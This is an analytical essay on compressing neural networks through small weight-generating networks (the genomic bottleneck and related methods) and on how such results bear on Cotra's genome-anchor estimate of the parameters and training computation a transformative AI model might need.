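How much people had to design is best measured by counting the code and settings, plus any libraries, filters and training data they built for the purpose. By that measure, AlphaZero and a large language model are both small. The count leaves out the experiments people ran to find the right settings, so it measures the size of the finished design rather than the effort behind it.

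The recipe is the wrong measure of how much a working system contains, because the system has to answer without repeating its training. A phone that performs a trillion operations a second would need about 23,000 years to run the recipe for the 8-billion-parameter model, even if it had all the text. It can use the trained weights immediately, and they take up 4 gigabytes at 4 bits each. Epiplexity is closer to measuring what a working system contains, but it describes the best model of some data within a time limit, not the contents of any particular file. The distinction between a recipe and its result also matters for the genome, which could be more like a recipe or more like a set of weights.

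## Small networks that generate large ones

The human genome is too small to list the brain's connections one by one. *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck* (Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues, 2024) estimates that writing out the wiring of the human cortex would take at least 10¹⁵ bits, more than 100,000 times as many as the genome holds. The genome of the roundworm *C. elegans* could list the worm's connections, because it has room for about 200 million bits and the worm's 302 neurons have only about 91,000 possible connections. The human genome has to rely on wiring rules, such as "connect to your four nearest neighbours", which describes a grid of any size. Shuvaev and colleagues trained small networks to generate the weights of large ones, to test whether compact rules can also describe networks that do useful work.

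### Labels in, weights out

In one experiment on handwritten digits, every neuron in the large network has a ten-bit label. A small network, the generator, takes the labels of two neurons and outputs one number, the weight of the connection between them. Running it once for every connection fills in a whole weight matrix. The labels are loosely modelled on the surface molecules that help growing nerve cells find their partners.

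The large network has 784 inputs (one for each pixel), 800 hidden neurons and 10 outputs. A pixel's label gives its two coordinates in five bits each, using a code in which neighbouring positions differ by a single bit, so the generator can easily give neighbouring pixels similar weights. A hidden neuron's label is a serial number.

A small generator can't reproduce just any trained network, so the large network has to settle on weights that the generator can produce. The training loop alternates between the two:

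1. Give the large network random weights and train it on 10,000 images.
2. Train the generators to predict the resulting weights from the labels.
3. Replace the large network's weights with the generators' predictions.
4. Train the large network on more images, and repeat from step 2, for 500 rounds in total.

This failed at first for a deeper network that classified photographs, because untrained generators produced weights from which the network couldn't learn. Shuvaev and colleagues therefore mixed the generated weights with the trained ones. The trained weights made up e^(−*n*/20) of the mix in round *n*, which is below 1 percent after 100 rounds.

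Step 2 writes what the large network has learned back into its "genome". Shuvaev and colleagues acknowledge that real evolution doesn't work this way, but the difference doesn't affect the size of the result.

Networks that generate the weights of other networks are called hypernetworks, a term from a 2016 paper by Ha, Dai and Le. *A Survey of Weight Space Learning* describes a design in which the generator takes a short list of numbers for each layer and outputs all of that layer's weights. The generator is trained directly on the large network's error. *NeuroAI for AI Safety* (2024) describes a stochastic version of the genomic bottleneck that generates a probability distribution for the weights and draws them at random from it. This version performs better than the original at high compression.

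### Parameters and accuracy

The large digit network has 784 × 800 + 800 × 10 weights and 810 biases, or 636,010 parameters. Each of its two weight matrices has its own generator, with 20 inputs, hidden layers of 30 and 10 neurons, and one output. Including biases, a generator has

$$(20\times30+30)+(30\times10+10)+(10\times1+1)=951$$

parameters. A third generator, with 61 parameters, produces the hidden neurons' biases, and the file stores the ten output biases directly. The total is 2 × 951 + 61 + 10 = 1,973, which is 322 times smaller than the large network. At 32 bits per number, that is 63,136 bits, or about 0.1 bits for each generated weight.

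The table gives accuracy on new images before any further training. Ordinary training reached 98 percent on the digits and 89 percent on CIFAR-10, the collection of small photographs. Guessing would score 10 percent on either.

| Task | Parameters in the large network | Parameters in the generators | Compression ratio | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | 636,010 | 1,973 | 322 | 94% |
| Digits | 636,010 | 1,353 | 470 | 91% |
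| Digits | 636,010 | 613 | 1,038 | 79% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 14,958 | 92 | 76% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 9,378 | 146 | 72% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1,369,738 | 3,798 | 361 | 56% |

Shuffling the digit network's generated weights lowered its accuracy to chance, so the generators had learned where each weight belongs as well as the overall distribution of weight values.

Shuvaev and colleagues also compressed networks trained by reinforcement learning. A network of 3.3 million parameters that played the video game BeamRider kept nearly its full score at a compression ratio of 3,571, and Space Invaders gave similar results. The network for HalfCheetah, a task in which a simulated animal learns to run, had only 6,092 parameters. At a ratio of 4.9, it started close to its fully trained performance, and higher ratios lowered the starting performance modestly.

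### Further learning and transfer

On CIFAR-10, the generated networks started out more accurate than randomly initialized networks, but from any given accuracy, both improved at the same rate.

Transfer to new tasks gave mixed results. Generated weights from the digit task made learning to classify clothing slightly slower than random weights did. Weights from CIFAR-10 were more useful for reading house numbers in street photographs. Copying all the trained weights cut training from about 20 passes through the data to one, and generated weights did equally well, although the generators had only about a hundredth as many parameters.

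Generated weights even led to faster learning than copied ones when only the early layers were carried over. With just the first layer carried over, the network reached 50 percent accuracy after 3.2 passes using generated weights and 4.8 using copied ones. Early layers tend to detect general features of images, and the generators seem to have kept those features and dropped some detail specific to CIFAR-10. Carrying over the last two layers instead slowed learning.

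HalfCheetah gave a similar result. Ordinary training often taught the animal to tumble or slide on its back, which earned a good score. The generated networks made it run normally. When gravity increased by half, they performed badly at first but recovered within several hundred attempts, much faster than the uncompressed networks.

### What the compression ratios depend on

Shuvaev and colleagues did not compare their generators with pruning or rounding at equal size, and they say they did not try to compete with the best compression methods. The intrinsic-dimension experiments of Li, Farkhoor and colleagues allow a rough comparison with training in a random subspace. Their digit network needed 750 trained numbers to reach about 90 percent accuracy, and the generators needed between 613 and 1,353. On CIFAR-10, a random subspace with 2,900 numbers gave 70 percent accuracy, while generators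 with 9,378 gave 72 percent. Random subspaces therefore seem to use stored numbers at least as efficiently as generators, although the large networks in these experiments had different designs.

The generators still have the higher compression ratio on CIFAR-10, 146 compared with 21, because the network they generate has 22 times as many parameters. One can always raise the ratio by starting from a larger network than the task needs. BeamRider and HalfCheetah show the same effect, with generators of roughly 900 and 1,200 parameters but ratios of 3,571 and 4.9.

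The tasks also require little information. Telling ten digits apart takes far less than a network of 636,010 parameters can hold, and in BeamRider, training only doubled the score of a random network. Shuvaev and colleagues also report excellent compression on ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. But accuracy dropped from digits to CIFAR-10 even though the generators had several times as many parameters, which suggests that compression ratios fall quickly as tasks get harder.

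### Generating a modular memory network

*Distilling a Modular Reservoir Through a Genomic Bottleneck* (Hamidi, Khajehabdollahi and colleagues, 2026) applies the idea to recurrent networks, using two memory tasks on a stream of 0s and 1s. In one task, the network outputs whether the number of 1s among the last *n* digits is odd or even. In the other, it outputs whether the latest digit matches the one *n* steps earlier. A single network has to do this for every *n* up to a limit *N*.

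The network is a chain of modules with 20 to 80 neurons each. After training the first module, Hamidi and colleagues copied its internal connections into every later one and kept them fixed. A recurrent network with fixed internal connections is called a reservoir. They added another module each time accuracy passed 98 percent. The weights between modules can't simply be copied, so they either trained these weights directly or used a generator with three layers of 16 neurons to produce them. For each weight, the generator takes the index numbers of the module and the two neurons being connected, and turns each number into a list of ten learned values.

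A network with 80-neuron modules and *N* = 40 has about 243,000 weights between modules. The generator has 2,000 to 3,000 parameters, going by the stated layer sizes. Each added module requires 6,400 more weights with direct training but only about ten more numbers in the generator.

The generated weights were also much simpler than the directly trained ones. Hamidi and colleagues counted the singular-value components needed to reconstruct the weights with 90 percent fidelity. A generated matrix between two 80-neuron modules needed at most seven, while a random matrix of that size needs about 40. In a comparison across the first 30 modules, the generated weights needed two to six components and the directly trained ones more than 20. Low-rank factorization, which works badly on ordinary language models, would work well here. The generated weights are simple partly because the generator is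 a smooth function of the module's number, which gives neighbouring modules similar weights.

Hamidi and colleagues then added random noise to the weights between modules. With fewer than 60 neurons per module, the generated networks kept more of their accuracy than the directly trained ones. But the noise had the same absolute size for both, while the weights differed in scale, so some of the advantage may come from larger weights rather than better wiring. Training the generators was less reliable, and some random starts took much longer than others to begin solving the tasks.

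Telling whether a count is odd or even is close to an ideal task for a generator, because every module performs the same simple step of combining one more digit with the result so far. A rule that repeats similar wiring 40 times is therefore a good solution. The experiment shows that a short rule can wire a network for a task that has a short solution.

### Networks that nobody trained to be generated

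Compression ratios are far lower when the large network's weights are fixed in advance. In *Big2Small*, Liao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained small networks to output each weight of already trained image classifiers from the weight's row and column. Using the small networks alone made the files only 1.4 to 1.9 times smaller. Rounding the small networks' own weights reduced the size further.

At equal size, this method did about as well as ordinary rounding. A 12.6-megabyte version of ResNet-50, or about 4 bits per original weight, scored 74.0 percent on ImageNet, compared with 77.7 percent for the original. The best 4-bit rounded version of a similar size scored 73.3 percent, but it also used 4-bit activations, while Liao and colleagues used 8-bit ones. For ResNet-18, a 7.6-megabyte version scored 71.2 percent, and 8.4-megabyte rounded versions scored 70.5 to 72.8 percent.

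An earlier method, *NeRN* (2022), made the weights easier to predict by adding a smoothness constraint to the original network. *Enhancing Accuracy and Parameter-Efficiency of Neural Representations for Network Parameterization* (2024) reports that NeRN's training tends to become unstable when the generator is smaller than the original network, which is the only case that saves space. Trained weights look much like random noise, which a short rule can't predict. The genomic bottleneck avoids this problem by changing the large network until its weights follow a rule.

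No published study appears to test the genomic bottleneck on a large language model. In an announcement from Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where the genomic bottleneck research was done, Shuvaev suggested that a phone could one day unfold a language model layer by layer. *HyperZip* (2026) describes generating all of a large language model's weights as unstable and too resource-intensive to be practical. Recent hypernetworks for language models generate only a low-dimensional part of the weights.

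The closest test is *Hyper-Compression* (Fan, Fan and colleagues, 2024), which also cites the genome as its inspiration. The method stores one whole number for each pair of weights, and a fixed formula turns that number into values close to the original pair. It made Llama-2-7B 2.6 times smaller, at about 6.2 bits per weight, while the average test score fell by less than 1 percent. A 4-bit method that used calibration data had a lower (better) perplexity. In effect, the formula is a codebook that needs no stored table. Every pair of weights still takes its own bits, so the file size grows in proportion to the model, unlike that of a genome-style generator.

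### Why there is no fixed number of bits per weight

With rounding, each code belongs to one weight or a small group, so doubling the number of weights doubles the number of bits. In a generator, a single number can affect hundreds of thousands of weights, so no particular bits belong to any one weight.

The size of the generator also barely depends on the size of the network it produces. Koulakov, Shuvaev and Zador (2021), in the first version of the genomic bottleneck paper, point out that the length of neuron labels grows only with the logarithm of the number of neurons. If the digit network had 1,600 hidden neurons instead of 800, their labels would need 11 bits instead of 10, which would add 30 weights to each of the two main generators and 5 to the one for biases. The large network would gain 636,000 parameters and the generators only 65, so the average would fall from 0.10 to 0.05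 bits per weight, though this average doesn't measure how much a weight can hold.

Generating a network's weights this way greatly reduces how much the network can store. With 63,136 bits, the generators can produce at most 2⁶³¹³⁶ different networks, however many weights each one has. The digit network could therefore hold at most about 63,000 bits of random data when the generators set its weights. If its weights were trained directly, a network of that size could hold about 1.3 million bits, at the 2 bits per parameter that Allen-Zhu and Li measured in language models.

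This limit matters little for recognizing digits, but it would matter for a language model that has learned millions of unrelated facts, because the generator would have to store those facts itself. High ratios are plausible for the parts of a network that follow general rules, but much less plausible for the parts that store facts.

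## The genome anchor's rule of one parameter per byte

The human genome guides the growth of a brain with far more connections than the genome could list. Cotra reasoned that evolution searched through compact genomes that coded for large brains instead of searching directly through all possible large brains. She inferred that if AI researchers can compete with evolution at this kind of search, a transformative model might need only about 750 million learned parameters, one for each byte of the genome, even if it does as much computing as a brain.

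### The hypothesis in numbers

Her estimate combines the parameter count with the computation needed to run the model and the length of a training episode. She measures the computation in arithmetic operations (FLOP) per subjective second. A subjective second is the time a model takes to process as much data as a human does in one second. In an example that Epoch AI quotes, a language model processes three or four words in that time. The length of a training episode is the amount of experience it takes to tell whether a change has made the model better or worse.

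| Quantity | Cotra's assumption or result |
|---|---|
| Parameters | 750 million, uncertain by a factor of about 1,000 either way |
| Computation to run the model | about 10¹⁶ operations per subjective second |
| Length of a training episode | 1 to 32 subjective years, about 5 on average |
| Computation to train the model | median of about 3 × 10³³ operations |
| Weight in the overall forecast | 10 percent |

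The figure of 10¹⁶ operations per second is ten times her central estimate for the human brain. The episodes are long because she assumed that training must produce some ability that evolution selected for, such as learning new skills from little experience, and that judging such an ability takes about as long as a human generation. One five-year episode takes about 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations, so the median total equals roughly 2 billion episodes, or two to three for each parameter.

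The low parameter count greatly reduces the estimate. Another of Cotra's hypotheses also assumes brain-like computation and long episodes, but with an ordinary neural network, which would have about 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters. Its median is 10³⁸ operations, about 30,000 times the genome anchor's.

Cotra wrote in a footnote that a more careful estimate than this byte count would consider how human-designed architectures compare with the genome, and what fraction of the genome deals with the relevant features of brain development. When she shared the draft in *Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), she described its numbers as "very much in flux".

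### Five premises

The argument depends on five claims:

1. The human genome holds about 750 megabytes of information.
2. The genome corresponds to the learned parameters of a model.
3. One parameter is worth one byte.
4. A model with so few parameters can direct as much computation as a brain performs.
5. Current training methods can find the right values for those parameters.

Rounding, pruning and memorization experiments are direct evidence only about how many bits a parameter is worth. That number has a small effect on Cotra's forecast compared with her uncertainty about the parameter count. She assumed that the number of training episodes grows roughly as the 0.8 power of the parameter count, so four times as many parameters would need about three times as many episodes. Her range of uncertainty goes up to a thousand times as many parameters, which would need about 250 times as many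 episodes.

Experiments with small networks that generate large ones also give some evidence that few parameters can direct a lot of computation. But no compression experiment can show whether the genome is the right thing to compare with a model's parameters.

### The genome as a training recipe

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, made that objection in comments on Cotra's draft. He mentions the comments in *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* (2021) and developed the case further in *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI*, which distinguishes an inner algorithm from an outer one. When a program learns to play Pac-Man, the inner algorithm takes the screen as input and chooses moves, while the outer algorithm edits the inner one to make it play better. In the evolution of the brain, natural selection is the outer algorithm, and the brain runs the inner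 one.

But the brain also learns. If humans learned nothing during their lives, the genome would have to supply everything an adult brain can do, and comparing it with trained weights would make sense. Since they do learn, Byrnes proposed a different comparison:

| In biology | In the genome anchor | In Byrnes's comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Genome | Learned parameters | Learning algorithm, architecture and settings |
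| Synapses of an adult | No clear counterpart | Learned parameters |
| One lifetime | One training episode | One complete training run |
| Many lifetimes | One complete training run | Repeated runs with adjusted settings |

In this comparison, the size of the genome indicates how complicated a learning algorithm has to be. The parameter count should instead be close to the number of synapses, which Cotra puts at 10¹⁴ to 10¹⁵. The genome is like the code and settings that produce a language model's weights. Its 750 megabytes would be a generous upper limit on the length of the learning algorithm, because the genome also has to build the rest of the body.

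Treating the genome as a recipe would also change the forecast far more than using a different number of bits per parameter. In his comments, Byrnes guessed that researchers would need 10 to 100 full training runs, each as long as a human lifetime. In *Brain-inspired AGI and the “lifetime anchor”* he thought one or two might be enough, along with many smaller experiments. Cotra's median estimate for one lifetime-scale run is about 10²⁸ operations, allowing for human designs being less efficient than the brain. Even a hundred such runs would take 1/3,000 of the computation in the genome anchor's estimate.

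But a young deer can walk soon after birth, so its genome must supply something closer to partly trained weights as well as a recipe. Byrnes placed the truth between the two comparisons, but much closer to the one that treats synapses as the parameters.

The genome anchor can also allow for learning during life. Its training episodes last for years, so a model could learn a great deal within each one. The 750 million parameters would then describe a good learner, and the model would hold what it learned in temporary memory. Byrnes considered a version of this in which the genome corresponds to the weights of a recurrent network and the synapses to its changing internal state. He objected that such networks usually have more weights than state values, whereas the brain has more than 100,000 synapses for every byte of the genome. The comparison would therefore work only for an architecture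 very unlike the usual ones.

### What the environment supplies

A genome can be short partly because it relies on structure in the world, much as a short program can do a lot by calling a large library. If parents reliably show their children pictures of bears, the genome doesn't have to describe a bear for every child to learn the concept. It only has to produce children who pay attention to what their parents point at. A genome could also contain instructions for reusing what the brain has learned, such as copying a circuit from one region to another.

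This is the conditional complexity *K(x | y)* from the discussion of training recipes, with the environment as *y*. In any given environment, the genome's six billion bits can still select among at most 2^(6 billion) outcomes, far too few to set every synapse independently.

So the genome's small size is evidence for a small parameter count only in a system that then spends years learning in a rich environment, which fits the training episodes Cotra had in mind. The genome's size gives no reason to expect that a network with 750 million parameters could contain an adult's knowledge when first switched on.

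The cell and the womb raise a similar problem, because DNA does nothing without the machinery that reads it. Dinosaur DNA would probably not produce a dinosaur in an ostrich egg. The usual reply is that genomes also contain the instructions for building cells and wombs, so they add little to the total. A second reply is that one kind of womb can produce all the genetic variety of a species, so the differences must be in the DNA. But this covers only the differences between people and leaves open how much of what all humans share depends on something other than DNA.

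### Whether the genome is full

Much of human DNA seems to have no useful function, which suggests that evolution was not short of space. If more inherited knowledge had improved survival, the genome had room to store it. On this view, the genome's 750 megabytes is only an upper limit on how much information a brain needs, and the true requirement could be much smaller.

However, useful DNA is harder to maintain than unused DNA. Mutations damage the genome in every generation, and natural selection has to remove the harmful ones. Damage to unused DNA doesn't matter, so its existence shows only that organisms can sustain the extra copying. If one child in *n* goes on to reproduce in a stable population, selection can restore at most about log₂ *n* bits of information per generation, or 2 bits if *n* is 4. If mutations destroy more than that, the genome loses function over time.

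It isn't clear how tight this limit is. One can also treat the upkeep as fixed for each gene, so that a gene stays as long as its benefit outweighs the damage it suffers, however many other genes there are. A simpler reason why children inherit so little knowledge is that parents have no way to write what they have learned into their DNA, so a genome could lack that knowledge even with plenty of space.

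A more general argument is that search in a large space tends to find compact solutions. Suppose a system has 100 adjustable numbers, and one solution needs 10 of them to be right while another needs 50. The first leaves 90 numbers free, so it usually occupies a much larger part of the space, and a search that moves in small steps is more likely to find it. This is the same effect as the broad valleys in a network's loss. It applies to evolution as well as gradient descent, so both genomes and networks probably hold less information than their storage size suggests. Equal numbers of bytes would hold equal amounts of information only if genomes and networks had about the same share of unused capacity, and there is no particular reason to expect that.

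### Few parameters and a great deal of computation

Cotra was "quite skeptical" that researchers could soon design a model like the one the hypothesis describes. An ordinary network performs about 1 to 100 operations per parameter each time it runs. She expected a transformative model to run between 0.1 and 10 times per subjective second, based on how often synapses fire and how fast people speak, read and react. Together, these figures give 0.1 to 1,000 operations per parameter per second, while the genome anchor requires about 13 million.

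At 2 operations per parameter per token, a 750-million-parameter language model would have to process almost 7 million tokens per subjective second to do as much computing as the hypothesis assumes. Mixture-of-experts models do even less computing per parameter, because they use only a fraction of their parameters at each step.

A program can combine few learned parameters with a lot of computation. Cotra's example is the chess computer Deep Blue, which learned how to weigh different features of a position and otherwise relied on software that people had written. She saw a difficulty for the genome anchor here, because cutting the parameter count so sharply is a large step from machine learning towards ordinary programming and would require much more specific knowledge from the programmers. They would have to understand how the genome directs brain development, or invent something equally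 effective without understanding it.

She also argued that if such designs were easy to find, researchers would already be using them, because models with fewer parameters need less training data and the savings would be large.

The small generator networks of Shuvaev and colleagues make the idea more credible in principle, but they are weak evidence for compression on this scale. They reached a compression ratio of 3,571 on a video game, whereas compressing an ordinary network of 3 × 10¹⁴ parameters to 750 million would require a ratio of 400,000 on far harder tasks.

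### Finding the right values

Even if a suitable architecture exists, training may not find the right values for its parameters. Cotra pointed out that there is very little evidence about how well gradient descent would search for them. It might take a less direct path to a good solution, or need much longer to reach the same quality. Gradients might not be usable at all. In any of these cases, the training data needed would probably grow faster with the parameter count than it does for ordinary networks, and her estimate of 3 × 10³³ operations would be too low.

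The genome anchor hypothesis relies on gradients to keep its estimate to a moderate amount of computation. Epoch AI explains that it assumes a training process with the same structure as evolution but a much more efficient search. Cotra separately estimates that all animal brains over evolutionary history performed about 10⁴¹ operations, roughly 30 million times the genome anchor's median. If researchers had to search by trial and error, that difference would shrink.

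The generator experiments give a little evidence on this too, since training through a generator was sometimes unreliable even on small tasks.

### Counting training episodes

Cotra found another reading of her hypothesis more convincing. In this version, the model is a neural network with an ordinary number of parameters, and the genome is used only to estimate how many long training episodes the model needs. The network could learn most things from short examples, such as predicting the next word. Everything evolution selected for over whole lifetimes fits in a small genome, so a model may need to learn relatively little from episodes lasting years.

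The total computation comes out about the same. Running 750 million five-year episodes at 1.6 × 10²⁴ operations each takes 1.2 × 10³³ operations. Cotra's median for training the full network on short examples alone is about 10³¹, so the long episodes would account for nearly all of the computation.

This version doesn't require a strange new architecture, and the number of bits in a network weight no longer matters directly. It does require an exchange rate between genomic information and training episodes, and compression experiments provide no evidence for one. The amount a model learns from an episode also depends on the training method, as the experiments with secret codes showed.

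Cotra didn't think the genome was uniquely suited to be the guide here. She also considered a model in which a fixed share of the training data covers the shortest timescale, the same share of the remainder covers the next, and so on, from one second up to 32 years. The average episode lasts 4.4 years if that share is 20 percent and 15 minutes if it is 80 percent. A guess about how well short-term skills carry over to long-term ones can therefore change the estimate of training compute by a factor of 150,000.

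She proposed a test whose result counts against both readings. Mice have about as many base pairs as humans, so the same rule gives a mouse-like model 750 million parameters. She assumed that the model would use 10¹¹ operations per subjective second and would need one hour-long episode per parameter to learn how to pick up new video games quickly. Training would then have cost about $2.25 million in 2020, compared with about $200 million under her assumptions for an ordinary network. Companies could easily have afforded the lower cost, yet no model could learn a complex new game in a few minutes, despite various attempts. She called this substantial evidence against the hypothesis. It is weaker evidence against the first reading than against the second, because researchers can't train a genome-like architecture, whatever their budget, if they don't know how to build one.

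### The wider forecast by 2026

Cotra's framework has done better than its headline date. Her median date for transformative AI was about 2050, and in 2022 she moved it up to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026) credits her with anticipating the growth in computing but describes a date in the 2050s as no longer plausible. Her main error was underestimating algorithmic progress, the rate at which better methods reduce the computation needed for a given result. She expected about 30 percent a year, and the actual figure was about 200 percent. Together with faster growth in computing, this made effective computation grow 10.7-fold a year instead of 3.6-fold. With the corrected rates, a later version of the model gives about 2030.

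More recent forecasts are in the same range, although they use different milestones. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one forecaster moved his median for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. He defines that milestone as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

None of this tests the genome anchor, which had little influence on the overall date. According to Astral Codex Ten, the forecast barely changes if one keeps only the anchor that assumes an ordinary brain-sized network and episodes of hours to days.

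## Exchange rates between genomic bits and parameters

If we set aside the objections to the analogy and treat the genome as a model's learned parameters, we can find the model's size by dividing the genome's six billion bits by the number of bits each parameter holds. The experiments on rounding and memorization suggest several values for that number.

### From bits to parameters

| Bits per parameter | Parameters | Relative to Cotra's figure | Basis for the rate |
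|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 375 million | 0.5 | Storage in BF16 |
| 10.6 | 566 million | 0.75 | BF16 after lossless compression |
| 8 | 750 million | 1 | One parameter per byte |
| 4 | 1.5 billion | 2 | Rounding finished models |
| 3.6 | 1.7 billion | 2.2 | Memorizing random tokens |
| 2 | 3 billion | 4 | Memorizing facts |

The fewer bits a parameter holds, the more parameters a genome is worth, because it takes more of them to hold the same information. Evidence that weights hold less information than their file size therefore implies that more parameters are needed to match a genome, though it is easy to conclude that a smaller model would do.

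Each rate rests on a different assumption. The 16-bit rate treats every stored bit as useful, although rounding can remove most of them with little harm. Cotra chose 8 bits for convenience, but the figure has some experimental support. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models rounded to 8 bits per weight kept all their stored facts. The 4-bit rate is roughly the lowest precision at which the best methods for rounding finished models remain competitive, according to Maskey and colleagues. It assumes that damage should be measured by test scores rather than by lost facts, since Allen-Zhu and Li's models lost about two-thirds of their facts at 4 bits.

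The rates of 3.6 and 2 bits assume that training has filled the parameters with random data. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025), an earlier version of the study behind the 3.6-bit figure, lists the results for 16 small networks separately. With 16-bit training, capacity ranged from 2.86 to 3.94 bits per parameter, which would make the genome worth between 1.5 and 2.1 billion parameters. The researchers regard these figures as lower limits on capacity, because training may not find the best weights. If the true capacity is higher, the genome would be worth fewer parameters.

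Other kinds of network store less. *Local Redundancy* (2026) reports 1.7 bits per parameter for a time-series model and 1.0 for a vision model, which would make a genome worth 3.5 billion and 6 billion parameters, respectively. At the 0.785 bits per parameter that Song and Ye measured in two-layer transformers, a genome would be worth 7.6 billion parameters.

A capacity figure gives only the network size needed to memorize a given number of random bits. Allen-Zhu and Li estimate that a well-trained 7-billion-parameter model could store 14 billion bits, more than twice as many as the genome. But a network that had memorized the genome letter by letter could only reproduce it, and would have no information about how those letters build a brain.

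### Weights of different precision

Six billion bits would make six billion 1-bit weights, a much higher count, but each does less than a full-precision weight. Cotra's estimate of the training data comes from networks with ordinary weights, so a fair conversion has to use the number of bits per effective parameter. The next table applies the formula that Maskey and colleagues fitted to their k-means models.

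| Bits per weight | Weights in six billion bits | Full-precision equivalent |
|---|---|---|
| 1.25 | 4.8 billion | 1.5 billion |
| 2.25 | 2.7 billion | 1.3 billion |
| 4.25 | 1.4 billion | 1.0 billion |
| 8.25 | 727 million | 667 million |
| 16 | 375 million | 372 million |

The number of weights varies by a factor of 13, but the number of effective parameters by only a factor of 4. At 1.25 bits per weight, each effective parameter takes 4.0 bits, so the genome is worth 1.5 billion parameters, the same as at the 4-bit rate from rounding.

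The result depends somewhat on the format and the study. For evenly spaced grids, the fit by Maskey and colleagues gives 4.7 bits per effective parameter with ternary weights, which makes the genome worth about 1.3 billion parameters. The experiments by Frantar, Evci and colleagues gave 2.1 bits with 1-bit weights, or about 2.8 billion parameters.

Those figures come from the models' loss, which can fail to show that a model stores fewer facts. Paudel and Sheshappanavar counted stored facts directly. Their smallest 4-bit model, with 2.5 million parameters, stored 89 percent as much as a 16-bit model of the same size, so it needed about 4.5 bits to match each 16-bit parameter. At 25 million parameters, the share fell to 58 percent and the bits needed rose to 6.9. The genome would be worth 1.3 billion parameters at the first rate and 870 million at the second.

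The exchange rate for a mixture-of-experts model depends on whether we count all its parameters or only those used at each step. Allen-Zhu and Li found that such a model with 32 experts stored only 1.3 times less information than an ordinary model with the same total number of parameters, although it used just 8.8 percent of them at each step. That is about 1.5 bits per parameter if we count them all, or 17.5 bits per parameter in use. The genome would be worth 3.9 billion parameters at the first rate and 340 million at the second. The total is the better count for the genome anchor because Cotra sets the amount of computation separately.

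### How much of the genome to count

One way to estimate how much of the genome is useful is to look for purifying selection, which removes harmful mutations from a population and so makes useful DNA change more slowly. *8.2% of the Human Genome Is Constrained* looked for this effect in insertions and deletions of DNA letters. Species gain and lose functional DNA as they evolve, so the study compared species that separated at different times and extrapolated to the present. It estimated that 253 million base pairs, or 8.2 percent of the genome, are under selection (95 percent confidence interval: 7.1 to 9.2 percent).

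The estimated share of the genome under constraint depends on the method and the threshold. *Leveraging Base Pair Mammalian Constraint to Understand Genetic Variation and Human Disease* compares 240 mammal species and estimates that about 13 percent of the genome is under some constraint. Only 3.5 percent passes its strict test for individual bases.

The 25 percent saving from compression that Dynomight reports makes less difference.

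| Part of the genome | Bits | Parameters at 8 bits | At 4 bits | At 2 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 6 billion | 750 million | 1.5 billion | 3 billion |
| All of it, compressed | 4.5 billion | 563 million | 1.1 billion | 2.3 billion |
| 13% | 780 million | 98 million | 195 million | 390 million |
| 10% | 600 million | 75 million | 150 million | 300 million |
| 8.2% | 492 million | 62 million | 123 million | 246 million |
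| 3.5% | 210 million | 26 million | 53 million | 105 million |

Counting only roughly 10 percent of the genome, at 2 to 4 bits per parameter, gives 150 to 300 million parameters, which is less than Cotra's 750 million. Assuming fewer bits per parameter raises the count, but leaving out unused DNA lowers it by more. Compressing the remaining 10 percent by a quarter would give 113 to 225 million. That probably overcorrects, because removing DNA that isn't under selection already removes many of the repeated sequences that make up half or more of the genome.

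Even DNA under selection can hold less than 2 bits per letter. Cells read protein-coding DNA three letters at a time, and each of the 64 possible triplets stands for one of 20 amino acids or for "stop". A triplet takes 6 bits to store, but its meaning takes at most log₂ 21, or 4.4 bits. The remaining bits select among spellings that produce the same protein, like the ordering of neurons in a layer. This saves little across the whole genome, because only about 1 percent of it codes for proteins.

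Dynomight proposes accounting for all such redundancy by defining the genome's information content as the length of the shortest DNA, after compression, that would still produce a person with the same appearance and abilities. A similar measure for a network would be the size of the smallest file that could hold one that behaves the same. Nobody can measure the DNA's length, but Dynomight guesses that it is between 2 and 25 percent of the genome, or 120 million to 1.5 billion bits for one set of chromosomes. (The essay's total of 60 to 750 megabytes is too high because it counts the 2 bits per base pair twice.) At 2 bits per parameter, 1.5 billion bits is equivalent to 750 million parameters, which matches Cotra's figure only by coincidence.

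Dividing only the useful genomic bits by a capacity of 2 to 4 bits per parameter assumes that a model's parameters are full, which they may not be. Requential coding described a language model in only about 1 bit per parameter, and at that rate 10 percent of the genome would be worth 600 million parameters. If genomes and networks waste a similar share of their storage, correcting for waste in both brings the answer back towards the original estimate.

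### The effect on training computation

Cotra calculates the computation for training from the formula

$$\text{training operations} = F \times H \times K P^{\alpha}$$

where *F* is the number of operations per subjective second, *H* is the length of a training episode in subjective seconds, and *KP*^α is the number of episodes for a model with *P* parameters. She puts α at about 0.8. A different exchange rate changes only *P*, so it multiplies the total by

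$$\left(\frac{P_{\text{new}}}{750\text{ million}}\right)^{0.8}$$

In an ordinary network, more parameters also mean more operations per second (*F*), so four times the parameters would need about 12 times the training computation. The genome anchor fixes *F* at roughly the level of a brain regardless of the parameter count, so training computation would increase only about threefold.

| Assumption | Parameters | Training computation |
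|---|---|---|
| 16 bits per parameter | × 0.5 | × 0.57 |
| 4 bits per parameter | × 2 | × 1.7 |
| 2 bits per parameter | × 4 | × 3.0 |
| 10% of the genome, 4 bits | × 0.2 | × 0.28 |
| 10% of the genome, 2 bits | × 0.4 | × 0.48 |
| 3.5% of the genome, 8 bits | × 0.035 | × 0.07 |
| Low end of Cotra's margin | × 0.001 | × 0.004 |
| High end of Cotra's margin | × 1,000 | × 250 |

These ratios are more reliable than the absolute totals, which differ between sources. Epoch AI's summary gives a median of about 10³³ operations, while Cotra gives 3 × 10³³. That difference is as large as the effect of assuming 2 bits per parameter instead of 8.

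Cotra's margin of a thousandfold either way in parameter count covers every combination of genome share and bit rate in the earlier table. Training computation rises by a factor of 44 from the table's smallest result, 26 million parameters, to its largest, 3 billion, and by a factor of about 63,000 across her full margin. The length of a training episode contributes another factor of 32.

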